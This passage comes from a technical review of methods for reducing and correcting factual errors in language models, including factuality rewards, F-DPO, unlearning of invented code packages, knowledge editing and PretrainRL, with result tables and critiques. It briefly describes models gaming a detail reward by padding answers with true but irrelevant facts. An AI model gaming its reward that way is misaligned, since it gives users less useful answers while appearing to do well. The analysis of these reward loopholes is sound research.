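| Original | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
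| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

SFT gained 11 points of precision but lost a quarter of the true claims. DPO avoided this loss, probably in part because of the length rule, and ended with slightly more true claims than the original model. But its answers became less helpful, and GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers in more than six out of ten comparisons. GRPO matched DPO's precision, added more true claims and kept the answers helpful.

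The comparison favours GRPO because its reward also covered helpfulness, while the DPO pairs were chosen without considering it. When Chen and colleagues rewarded precision alone, GRPO's answers won 43.5% of comparisons. Online training may therefore explain about 6 points of the 17-point gap between the two methods, and the broader reward the other 11.

### Rewards for detail and relevance

The full reward has three parts:

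R = F/(T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · H

F is the number of true claims and T the number of all claims. H is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from a reference model, and 0 otherwise. The 1 in the first denominator prevents division by zero, but it also favors longer answers. That fraction is 0.83 for an answer with 5 true claims out of 5 and 0.86 for one with 18 out of 20, even though the 5-claim answer has a larger share of true claims.

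It does not close the loophole, because an answer with 10 true claims out of 10 gets 0.91. Either the second or the third term can offset that. With λ at 0.1 and natural logarithms, the 10-claim answer totals 1.149 and the 20-claim answer 1.152. With λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, the 20-claim answer gets 0.96 if only that answer wins the judge's comparison, while the 10-claim answer stays at 0.91.

Rewarding detail also means a model can earn reward by adding correct facts that are only loosely related to the question. When Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was, it said that he was an immigration lawyer and that details of his work were not readily available, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The researchers tested several versions of the reward with GRPO.

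| Reward | Precision | True claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision and few unsupported claims was the least helpful, because it padded its answers with true but irrelevant statements. A count of true claims is therefore weak evidence that a model recalls more of what someone asked about. The GRPO model in the main comparison, which is the version with both precision and the judge, gives stronger evidence. Its answers contain 5.5 more true claims and 11.3 fewer unsupported ones than the original model's, and GPT-4o slightly prefers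 them. All these measurements are automatic, and nobody checked a sample by hand.

Rewarding a model for covering a checklist of facts can encourage answers that are both detailed and relevant. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) samples eight answers to each question from the untrained model, checks their claims against Wikipedia and lists the important true ones. The reward includes the share of this list that an answer covers. If the list has 20 items, an answer with five claims can cover at most a quarter of it, and general facts don't count towards this share unless they are on the list. The reward also includes precision, and a separate model scores the truth of claims outside the list. With Qwen2.5 models, this method balanced precision and coverage better than rewarding FActScore alone, which consistently reduced coverage.

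The checklist is also a direct way to consolidate knowledge, since it contains only true statements that the model made at least once in eight attempts. But it can't reward a fact that the model knows but didn't state in any of those attempts.

### Flipping pairs that favour a falsehood

Many developers already have large collections of preference pairs that people or models labelled for general quality. In some of these pairs, the labeller preferred a confident falsehood to a plain truth. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) corrects such pairs with a method called F-DPO.

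GPT-4o-mini labels every answer as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. For example, if annotators preferred an elaborate answer naming Sydney as Australia's capital over the single word "Canberra", F-DPO makes "Canberra" the preferred answer. After adding answers with deliberately inserted errors, the researchers had 45,000 pairs. In 20,000 of them, the preferred answer was factual and the rejected one was hallucinated. Both answers were factual in 15,000 pairs and hallucinated in 10,000.

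For the 20,000 mixed pairs, F-DPO also subtracts a constant λ from the DPO margin Δ, so the loss becomes −log σ(β(Δ − λ)). The main experiments set λ to 100. If β is 0.1, training initially pushes Δ up nearly twice as hard as in ordinary DPO. The push falls to half its starting strength only when Δ reaches 100, compared with 11 in ordinary DPO. This longer push could make likelihood displacement worse.

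The researchers tested the models on held-out preference data and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions. The table gives hallucination rates in percent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Model | Held-out data: original | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: original | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
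| Llama-3-8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse on the held-out data, which supports checking preference pairs for truth. On the same data, F-DPO beat DPO for every model and beat the original model for all but the smaller Gemma. For Qwen3-8B, flipping alone lowered DPO's rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the constant alone lowered it to 15.0%, so most of the gain came from the constant.

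On AlpacaEval the gains nearly vanish, and three models do slightly worse than before training. The held-out results may partly reflect GPT-4o-mini's scoring tendencies, since it both labelled the training answers and judged the results. Some of the measured improvement has little to do with facts, because the labelling instructions count vague or incomplete answers as hallucinated. In one published example, GPT-4o-mini gave a factuality score of 1 out of 10 to a reply that went along with a request to break encryption, and a 9 to a refusal.

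### Who checks the claims

Tian and colleagues also tried a check that needs no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as what instrument Yo-Yo Ma plays, and Llama answered it 20 times. The claim's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one. The table compares the two checks by the average number of true and false claims per answer.

| Model and task | SFT: true / false | DPO with Wikipedia check | DPO with the model's confidence |
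|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 / 12.2 | 14.8 / 3.8 | 10.6 / 2.9 |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 / 5.2 | 17.1 / 2.0 | 11.3 / 2.1 |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 / 6.3 | 10.9 / 4.5 | 12.3 / 6.9 |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 / 6.8 | 12.5 / 3.5 | 11.4 / 4.8 |

Using the Wikipedia check increased true claims and reduced false ones in all four tests. Using the model's confidence instead reduced false claims in three tests, but it also reduced true ones. The Wikipedia check has an advantage because the final test also used Wikipedia. Human raters still confirmed a large gain for Llama 1, whose accuracy on biographies rose from 58% to 85% by their ratings.

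A flaw in the confidence score may explain part of the difference. The score measures how consistently the model answers a question, regardless of what the biography claims. If Llama answers "cello" 19 times out of 20, the claim that Yo-Yo Ma is a flutist also scores 0.95. The score therefore favours subjects on which the model is consistent, but does not directly favour correct claims about them.

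Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, instead showed the model each claim and used the probability it gave to "True". They averaged these probabilities over each answer's claims and built DPO pairs from the averages. Because the model was overconfident, they first trained it to judge its own sampled answers to tens of thousands of questions. They labelled those answers by comparing them with gold answers, so the judge's training used outside knowledge. On biographies, this training raised FActScore by about 4 points over the untrained judge, about as much as the whole method gained over the original model.

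Self-checking works best when a model's wrong answers vary. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong ones 10% each, the most common answer is correct, and training on it consolidates the fact. But Gemma 2 usually names BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58. A check that scores each claim by how often the model repeats it would make BMW the positive example, and DPO would strengthen the error. Asking the model whether each claim is true helps only if it is better at judging claims than at answering the original question.

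Checking against an outside source catches that error but can't distinguish a lucky guess from knowledge, so training can reward guesswork. Requiring both outside support and some consistency across samples would remove many of these guesses as well as the confident errors. But requiring too much consistency would also discard the partly known facts that made the best training examples for PaLM 2.

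## Forgetting false answers

When a model almost never gives the right answer and the researcher has no gold answer, training can still make the false answer less likely. Researchers call this forgetting or unlearning, but they use these words for three different outcomes.

### Suppression, erasure and replacement

Gemma 2 gives BMW a probability of 0.76 as the maker of the Volvo B58 bus. Suppose training lowers this to 0.02. Suppression means the model outputs "BMW" less often. Erasure means the association between the bus and BMW is no longer in the parameters. Replacement means another answer, which may be true, false, a refusal or nonsense, has taken BMW's place.

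These outcomes can occur together. Suppression always involves some replacement, though the lost probability may scatter so widely that no single answer stands out.

A researcher can tell the outcomes apart by questioning the model before and after training. Asking the trained question 100 times shows how often the model still answers "BMW", and sorting the other answers shows what has replaced it. To test for erasure, the researcher needs questions that training did not use, such as a rewording of the trained question, the question "Which buses does BMW make?" or a true-or-false question about the claim. Some models agree with almost any claim, so the test also needs a comparison, such as the same questions about another bus that the model never linked to BMW.

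| Outcome | "BMW" in the trained wording | "BMW" in the other questions | Remaining answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression only | Rare | More common for the B58 than for the other bus | Any |
| Possible erasure | Rare | Equally common for both buses | Any |
| Replacement | Rare | Either | One answer dominates |

Equal results for the two buses do not prove erasure, because nobody can ask every possible question. Researchers have often recovered material that a model seemed to have forgotten.

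The test should also cover knowledge the model should keep. Training that broke every link between "BMW" and "B58" would also remove the true fact that BMW makes an engine called the B58. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a problem of drawing boundaries. If the definition of what to forget is too narrow, the claim survives in paraphrases, and if it is too broad, training deletes related knowledge.

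### Why errors are harder to target than documents

Most research on unlearning starts from a known set of texts, such as private records. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional test as a comparison with a second model trained from scratch without those texts. Retraining a large language model is rarely feasible, so in practice researchers check that the model has lost the content of those texts and kept everything else.

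Researchers who want a model to forget false answers have no list of what to remove. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday, it had probably not read any of them in a text about Kalai. There was no document to delete, and a retrained model would have guessed again. Researchers have to find such errors by asking the model questions, and they miss any that their questions don't bring out.

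The model's errors also change during training. In the Toledo example, suppressing Belmopan made Belize City more likely. A list of false answers compiled before training therefore goes out of date as training succeeds.

### Teaching a code model to stop inventing packages

In *LLM Ghostbusters*, Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026) introduced Adaptive Unlearning, a method for errors that nobody can list in advance. They tested it on models that write Python code. Python programs often rely on packages, ready-made software that programmers download from a public registry, the Python Package Index (PyPI). Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register an invented name and upload harmful code under it, which then reaches anyone who follows the model's advice.

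A program can detect these errors. For each of 20 programming tasks, the model writes code and then answers two questions, one about which packages the code requires and one about which would be useful for the task. The program looks up every name in a copy of PyPI's list that the researchers saved before the experiments, and counts any name not on the list as invented.

The program then labels every word of the model's answer. One prompt asked how to write a fast web framework that supports the WSGI and ASGI standards. The model recommended packages that were named after the standards but were not on the list.

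| Words | Label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Names on the list, such as "uvicorn" and "wsgiref" | Reinforce | SFT loss |
| Invented names, here "wsgi" and "asgi" | Suppress | NPO loss |
| Everything else, including code and punctuation | Hold steady | SFT loss with a separate weight |

The full loss is the weighted sum

L = 1.00 · L_reinforce + 1.25 · L_suppress + 1.00 · L_hold

An early version without the third label badly damaged the model's coding ability and sometimes made it write without stopping. Applying the SFT loss to the surrounding words keeps the model close to its existing way of writing, because it wrote those words itself.

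With these weights, however, the formula as printed treats the words to reinforce and the words to hold steady identically. It amounts to SFT on the model's own answers, except that it suppresses the invented names. Because there are few real package names, they would get extra emphasis, but only if the program averages the loss over each label separately.

Because the errors shift, the method collects new ones in each round. The current model writes five new answers per prompt, the program checks and labels them, and the model trains on them for up to 20 passes. The repeated passes seem necessary. With a single pass per round, 13.8% of the recommended packages were still invented at the end, versus 4.0% with 14 passes.

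The method also rewords the prompts, so that the model does not merely learn to avoid certain names after certain sentences. It stops using a prompt when the new answers contain no invented packages, or after five rounds. The model then rewords the original prompt, keeping the same goal and the same need for packages. Without rewording, more than 10% of the packages in the test were invented. Six rewordings per prompt reduced this to 3.9%, but ten reduced it only to 6.3%.

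### Fewer invented packages

Spracklen and colleagues trained two DeepSeek-Coder models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters. They compared the full method with each half of it, with gradient ascent and NPO, and with partial model collapse, which trains a model on a selection of its own outputs. The table shows the percentage of recommended packages that the models invented and their average score on four sets of programming problems.

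| Method | 7B: invented | 7B: coding score | 16B: invented | 16B: coding score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.2 | 67.0 | 27.8 | 77.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 7.2 | 67.0 | 13.8 | 77.4 |
| NPO | 14.2 | 66.1 | 17.6 | 76.2 |
| Partial model collapse | 11.8 | 51.7 | 16.7 | 67.8 |
| Reinforcement only | 12.1 | 68.1 | 24.1 | 64.0 |
| Suppression only | 12.4 | 68.7 | 7.1 | 62.0 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 2.6 | 68.6 | 6.1 | 73.2 |

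Both models invented the fewest packages after Adaptive Unlearning. The method slightly improved the smaller model's coding score but lowered the larger model's by 4.2 points. The researchers suspect the drop occurred because the larger model uses only about 2.4 billion of its parameters for any one word, so each part receives a patchy training signal, but they did not test this explanation.

In the smaller model, about 12% of packages are still invented after suppression or reinforcement alone, which suggests that the two work much better together. But some of the full method's advantage may come from more training. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was five times as high as that of either half alone. It also made 20 passes over each batch of answers, compared with 5 for reinforcement and 10 for suppression.

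In the larger model, suppression alone was also trained for 20 passes, at a higher learning rate than the full method. It came within one point of the full method's result, while reinforcement alone achieved little. The full method's main advantage was a better coding score, though its lower learning rate may explain part of that too.

These figures do not show whether the model recommends more suitable packages. The measure is the share of recommended names that exist, so a model could improve it by naming fewer packages or by always naming a few famous ones. Spracklen and colleagues do not report how many packages the models named. In the web framework example, the probability moved to real packages, but PyPI's list shows only that a name exists. One of those packages, wsgiref, is a basic reference tool that comes with Python, and the prompt had asked for high performance.

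Training therefore suppresses the invented package names, and in at least some cases the model gives real names instead. The researchers did not test whether training also erased them, for example by asking the trained model whether one of the invented packages exists.

The check can also fail if an attacker has already registered an invented name, because the program then labels the name as real and training reinforces it. The method also needs a reliable list to check against. Spracklen and colleagues suggest bibliographic databases and software documentation as other suitable areas, but exclude open-ended factual claims.

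### How targeted the change was

Spracklen and colleagues call the method surgical and say that it generalizes to unseen prompts. The 40 test prompts were new, but ChatGPT had produced them by rewording each of the 20 training prompts twice, and the model had already been trained on rewordings of the same tasks. The test therefore shows that the improvement survives a change of wording, but not whether the model invents fewer packages for a new task, which is what a programmer would care about.

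The researchers also chose 20 unusually difficult tasks whose prompts made the models invent many packages, so the starting rates of 21% and 28% are higher than in ordinary use.

To show that the change was targeted, they measured the KL divergence from the original model on three kinds of text. The table gives the figures for the smaller model and the ratio of the change on packages to the change on each of the other two.

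| Method | Code | General instructions | Packages | Packages / code | Packages / instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 49 | 2.3 |
| NPO | 0.019 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 41 | 2.2 |
| Partial model collapse | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Adaptive Unlearning | 0.080 | 0.99 | 1.42 | 18 | 1.4 |

The researchers emphasize that Adaptive Unlearning changed answers about packages 18 times as much as code, but this ratio makes it the least targeted of the four methods. It also changed answers to general instructions unrelated to packages by 0.99, not far below the 1.42 for packages. The researchers tested coding but not the quality of these general answers, so it is unclear whether this change did harm.

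Adaptive Unlearning also removed the most errors, and a fair comparison would stop each method at the same error rate. But gradient ascent removed two-thirds of the invented packages with about a tenth as much change on package answers as Adaptive Unlearning. Removing the remaining errors seems to require much more change.

### What fills the gap

When no gold answer or list of real names is available, suppressing an answer doesn't determine what the model will say instead. Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, tested this on a Llama 2 model that had learned the fictitious authors in the TOFU benchmark. They used several methods to make the model forget some of these authors, then asked it where one author, Evelyn Desmet, was born. The original answer was Brussels.

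| Method | Answer after unlearning |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with training on facts to keep | A broken sentence about a lonely survivor on a ruined earth |
| NPO with training on facts to keep | "everybody." |
| ULD | London, England |
| Attention Shifting | "Nobody knows." |

ULD subtracts the scores of a small model, trained on the text to forget, from the main model's scores. The main model stayed fluent, but it replaced the old answer with a new, equally confident one. When asked about an author's parents, it answered that they were a businessman and a housewife, when the correct answer was a chef and a writer.

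The usual measure, forget quality, can be high despite such inventions because it measures how closely the model resembles one that never saw the forgotten authors. ULD scored 0.89 on it, and Attention Shifting scored only 0.17. A model that has never read about Desmet may well guess a birthplace, so an unlearned model that guesses looks successful by this measure, even though guessing is a failure when the goal is to reduce false answers.

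Attention Shifting is Tan and colleagues' own method. When a language model computes the next word, its attention mechanism gives each earlier word a weight. The method picks out the words that carry facts, mostly names, nouns and verbs, and multiplies their weights by 1 − λ. It then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Training adjusts a small set of added parameters until the model's attention matches these target weights. A second loss strengthens attention to the important words in texts that the model should keep.

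The suppression has to be nearly complete to work. Suppose that "father" has a weight of 0.5, "hairdresser" 0.3 and the neutral words 0.2 in total. After rescaling, the two fact-bearing words still have 44% of the attention with λ at 0.8, but only 4% with λ at 0.99. The experiments show a similar jump. The table compares the fall in word overlap with the original answers and the share of answers that GPT-4 judged to be plausible but false.

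| λ | Fall in overlap with the original answers | False answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 69% | 62% |
| 0.40 | 73% | 59% |
| 0.60 | 87% | 61% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 48% |
| 0.99 | 99% | 0% |

At 0.8, most of the original answers are gone, but almost half of the new ones are made up. This would look like a success if we measured only how often the model repeated its old answers.

At 0.99, the false answers disappear, and on reworded questions they stay at 7% or less. But the model gives odd replies instead, such as "blank." to one question and "nobody." to another. "Nobody knows" is also a false statement about Desmet's birthplace, although GPT-4 did not count it as one. "I don't know" would be more accurate, but the method does not train the model to say it. Training on an invented replacement would also give the model an answer, but it would teach the model a new falsehood.

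The model answered 76% of questions about the other authors correctly, 6 points more than before, and its accuracy on general knowledge fell by 3 points to 80%. Tan and colleagues describe the result as a change in behaviour, not complete erasure, and consider the method less suitable for updating facts. The experiments targeted known answers that the model had learned from a fixed set of texts, so they do not test the method on errors that researchers must first discover.

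### Finding errors without a registry

*Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses retrieved documents to search for errors in ordinary text. It starts with questions where the model is unsure how to begin its answer and the document search finds no clear match. The model answers the 512 highest-ranking questions once each.

A separate program then checks whether the documents support the phrase around each word of an answer. The probability the model gives each word is also averaged over eight runs, each with random parts of the network switched off. Words with little support and a low average probability count as hallucinated.

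The method then finds the 1% of units in each layer that contributed most to those words. Training sets how far to turn each of these units down so that the hallucinated words become less likely, while a KL penalty limits changes to the model's other text. The method suppresses hallucinations by design, since it leaves the original parameters unchanged.

A second checking program, not used in training, flagged 27.1% of the original model's output as unsupported, compared with 11.8% after training. The improvement was smaller when 20% of the evidence was contradictory or out of date, with 14.5% of the output still unsupported.

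This is encouraging because the method needs neither a registry nor a list of errors. But text that the retrieved documents don't support may still be true. Zhang and colleagues also do not report how many supported claims the model made before and after, so it could have reached the lower figure partly by writing less or by being vaguer. Most of their other tests measure how well the model forgets content that a benchmark had already marked for removal.

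Confident errors are also harder for the method to find. If a model says "BMW" with little hesitation in all eight runs, only the documents can reveal the mistake. The selected questions covered 73% of the passages that were unsupported but confident. The idea that hallucinations indicate faulty memories also fits some errors better than others. A guessed birthday may reflect a missing fact, and turning down the units behind the guess does not supply that fact. Zhang and colleagues accept that factual errors and missing knowledge may need correction instead.

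### Facts that other facts imply

A model that no longer states a claim may still retain facts from which someone could infer it. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has forgotten that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If it still retains the facts that the mountain has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, the forgotten fact is easy to infer.

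They tested this with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they selected 200 true facts that it knew. The facts came from YAGO3-10, a database built largely from Wikipedia and Wikidata. After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts that might link the subject of the forgotten fact to its object in up to three steps. The model could reply "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". They kept the facts to which it replied "Yes" with enough confidence, and OpenAI's o4-mini then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the forgotten one.

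The effectiveness score is the average percentage by which this rating fell after unlearning. The table shows four of the NPO results, first when the judge considered only the forgotten fact and then when it also considered related facts. The last column shows the share of the model's answers about other nearby facts that stayed the same.

| Model and training text | Effectiveness, fact alone | With related facts | Nearby answers unchanged |
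|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, sentences | 18% | 1% | 99% |
| Llama 3, questions | 69% | 59% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, sentences | 39% | 24% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5, questions, all parameters trained | 79% | 71% | 68% |

Across five unlearning methods, measured effectiveness fell by more than 30% in over half of the settings when the evaluation included related facts. The drop was small mainly where unlearning had also damaged nearby knowledge. In the most extreme case, a method that was 90% effective left only 18% of nearby answers unchanged. Removing a fact and everything that supports it seems to require removing much other knowledge.

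The test measures what a capable outsider could infer from the model's answers, but the model may never combine those facts itself. Some of the inferences are also weak. One model's answers became uncertain about whether the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto, but still stated that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned the building. The judge rated the forgotten fact as inferable, even though architects who work for a company do not design every building it owns. On 50 test facts, however, the judge's ratings agreed closely with those of three doctoral students.

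All the facts in this experiment were true, and true facts tend to fit with others that the model knows. Many false answers probably have less support and might be easier to remove. But a false answer can come from a true fact. A model that has forgotten its claim about BMW and the Volvo B58 bus would still know that BMW makes an engine called the B58, and it could make the same mistake again. Deleting that fact would be the wrong remedy, because the model needs to learn that Volvo makes a bus with the same name.

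## Correcting facts by setting the truth against the model's error

To correct a false answer, researchers need the gold answer. They usually ask the model a question, then run DPO with the gold answer as the positive example and the model's own answer as the negative one. For the Toledo question, the positive example would be Punta Gorda and the negative one Belmopan. This method assumes that the model's answer is wrong and that the model can learn the right one from the pair, but either assumption can be false.

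### The model's current answer as the negative

*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (Rozner, Battash and colleagues, 2024) applies the recipe to knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model without retraining it. In one example, the edit changes the winner of the football World Cup in Qatar from France to Argentina. The paper's method, KDPO, updates the negative during training. The model gives its most likely answer, is trained against that answer for eight steps, and then answers again. This repeats until the model gives the new answer or has completed ten rounds. If suppressing Belmopan made Belize City the model's most likely answer, Belize City would become the next negative.

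KDPO also changes how the model produces the negative. Suppose the new answer is that Lionel Messi was born in "Milan, Italy", a deliberately false example. The model would normally write "Rosario, Argentina". Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of "Argentina" after "Rosario", which weakens the true link between the city and its country. In KDPO, the model predicts each word of the negative from the question and the preceding words of the new answer. It still predicts "Rosario" first, but after "Milan" it predicts "Italy". The second words of the two answers match and cancel out of the loss, so training only has to change the city.

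The table shows results for LLaMA-2-7B after 500 successive edits from a dataset of invented facts. The last column is the average score on three tests of knowledge and common sense, on which guessing would score about 33%.

| Method | Edits that succeeded (%) | Unrelated answers unchanged (%) | General tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 62.1 |
| SFT on one layer | 93.5 | 18.1 | 53.3 |
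| DPO | 80.6 | 28.0 | 58.7 |
| KDPO | 92.8 | 47.8 | 61.9 |

KDPO was almost as successful as SFT and did much less damage, although it still changed more than half of the unrelated answers. Ordinary DPO did worse than KDPO on all three measures, but the two were about equal after only 100 edits. On one of the other datasets, DPO left slightly more unrelated answers unchanged than KDPO, 41.8% against 38.9%, according to scores elsewhere in the paper. The printed comparison with DPO makes KDPO's advantage look more consistent than it is, because for that dataset it seems to repeat KDPO's scores from a different one.

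Success in this table means only that the model gives the new answer, and the new answers here are false. Two of the other datasets have true new answers, one with recent facts and the other with corrections to biographies that GPT-3 wrote. KDPO succeeded on more than 90% of the edits to LLaMA-2-7B in both datasets.

### Storing new facts before contrasting them

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *PASTA*, taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the contents of 128 Japanese entertainment news articles published after its training data ended. For each article, another model wrote 200 paraphrases and 50 questions with answers. Each round of training had three stages: CPT on the paraphrases to store the facts, SFT on the questions to teach the model to answer them, and DPO to train it to prefer each gold answer over its own greedy answer.

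After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new questions about the same articles. Its accuracy was 2% before training, 54% after one round and at best 68% over seven rounds. With ten times as many training questions, it reached 82% after two rounds.

They also trained versions that left out one stage. The table gives accuracy on the new questions after the first round and the average over the first six rounds.

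| Training | First round (%) | Average of six rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CPT, SFT and DPO | 54 | 64 |
| Without CPT | 9 | 23 |
| Without SFT | 30 | 21 |
| Without DPO | 25 | 35 |

Contrastive training with DPO does little when the model has not stored the facts, but it adds a great deal after CPT and SFT. The gaps between the full method and the other versions are much larger than the margin of error, which is about 10 points for a score near 50% on 100 questions. Some of the difference may come from the amount of training, because the researchers did not give the shorter versions extra steps to replace the missing stage.

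It is less clear that DPO helped the model recall more. One question asked which three songs by Fujii Kaze had led a Billboard Japan chart. After SFT, the model named the right songs in the right order but added a false claim that one of them had been number one in Thailand for six weeks, and the judge marked the whole answer wrong. After DPO, the model stopped after the list, and the judge marked the answer right. In this case, the model had already recalled the fact before DPO, which taught it to leave out the false claim.

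Many of the negatives were also true, because the method used every sampled answer as a negative without checking it. In the main experiment, the model answered 33% to 49% of the sampled training questions correctly after SFT. In the second round of the best run, 59% of the answers were correct before DPO, and DPO still raised accuracy on those questions to 91%. SFT had just trained the model to write like the gold answers, so the true negatives may have differed from them mainly in their false additions.

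Learning the facts somewhat reduced the model's general ability. Its average score on a Japanese test of open-ended tasks fell from 4.42 to 3.81 over the seven rounds.

### Common answers that crowd out rare ones

Liu and colleagues aim to correct facts that a model has seen but rarely gives. They attribute many false answers to the imbalance between common and rare facts in training text. Suppose the text says 1,000 times that brand A's shoes are red and once that brand B's are blue. A model that ignores the brand and gives "red" a probability of 1,000/1,001 has an average cross-entropy loss of only 0.008 on the colour. Learning the exception would barely reduce this loss, and the model will say that brand B's shoes are red.

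Their method, PretrainRL, looks for these favoured falsehoods with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely partial answers, here 50, and extends them all. For each type of question, such as those about capitals, the researchers pool the 20 most frequent answers. Each training question gets five negatives drawn at random from the pool for its type. A negative is therefore a common answer to that type of question, but not necessarily the model's most likely answer to the question itself.

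The loss adds ordinary next-word training on the question and gold answer to DPO:

L = L_DPO + λ · L_CPT

Besides helping DPO to raise a very unlikely truth, the second term is meant to protect the model's command of language.

The training started from base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on PopQA and on a second set of questions, from Wikidata, about things like colours, materials and locations. The middle column is the share of PopQA questions for which the true answer was among the 50 that beam search found.

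| Training | PopQA accuracy (%) | Truth among 50 answers, PopQA (%) | Wikidata accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1 | 31.6 | 20.7 |
| DPO alone | 9.7 | 18.1 | 33.8 |
| Continued training alone | 30.0 | 60.4 | 37.4 |
| Both (PretrainRL) | 37.7 | 66.4 | 46.2 |

On PopQA, DPO alone made the model worse, while adding it to continued training gained almost 8 points. On the Wikidata questions, DPO alone raised accuracy by 13 points, probably because the truth was among the untrained model's 50 answers for 67% of those questions, compared with 32% on PopQA. DPO can promote an answer that the model is already fairly likely to give, but it is much less effective when the model rarely produces the correct answer.

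The choice of negatives also mattered. When the researchers drew them from the most common gold answers in PopQA instead of the model's own common answers, accuracy was 24.8%, below the 30.0% from continued training without negatives. Qwen3-8B also did worse with these negatives (35.5%) than without any (38.5%). These results fit the danger of lowering the probability of answers that the model did not already favour.

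All these accuracy figures measure how well the models learned facts they had trained on. The test used PopQA questions that were repeated three times in the training data, and the paper describes no held-out questions, so the results provide little evidence about whether PretrainRL improves recall of other facts. It also seems hard to teach rare facts this way, since Qwen3-4B still got 62% of the questions wrong. Larger models learned more. Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 63.4%.

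It is also unclear whether PretrainRL recovers knowledge the model already had. Liu and colleagues give the example "What is Yungay the capital of?" Before PretrainRL training, the model ranked the correct answer, Yungay Province, 29th, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. They take this as a sign of latent memory. But the answer repeats a name from the question, so the model could have guessed it, and at that probability it would almost never appear in a sample.

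To check for forgetting, they ran five general tests on Qwen3-4B.

| Test | Before (%) | PretrainRL (%) | SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-Eval (Chinese exam questions) | 50.8 | 49.1 | 29.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 52.4 | 52.0 | 31.8 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 14.5 | 17.2 | 0.3 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 83.6 | 81.0 | 0.5 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 71.8 | 66.1 | 4.0 |

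Liu and colleagues report no noticeable decline overall, although the score on BBH fell by almost 6 points. The collapse after SFT probably has more to do with the form of the answers than with lost ability, since a model that has learned to reply in a word or two can't work through an arithmetic problem. The tests also don't measure the damage that is most likely. Training the model not to say "Rome" when asked about obscure capitals could make it less likely to say "Rome" when that is the right answer, and only testing on held-out facts of the same type would reveal this.

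### When the rejected answer is true

In a later paper, Yamamoto and Kawahara examined what happens when many of the model's own answers are correct. They first used CPT to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct the contents of 265 stories and articles from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test. They then built 52,582 pairs from questions about the texts, with the gold answer as the positive and the model's answer as the negative. A judge model, GPT-5 mini, compared the negatives with the source texts and judged only about a third of them wrong.

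One question asked how a character named Charlie, the last man alive, responds to the Chrysler Building. The gold answer and the model's answer both chose option C and gave the same explanation, in 76 and 116 words respectively. DPO on this pair teaches no fact and makes a true answer less likely because of its length and wording. The model's answers were longer than the gold ones in about 98% of the multiple-choice pairs, so training penalizes longer answers throughout the data.

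Discarding the pairs in which both answers are true still leaves pairs that differ in style, and training on these pushes the model towards the style of the gold answers. Style-debiased DPO instead keeps the pairs with two true answers but swaps them, making the model's answer preferred and the gold answer rejected. F-DPO also swaps pairs, but only when the preferred answer is false.

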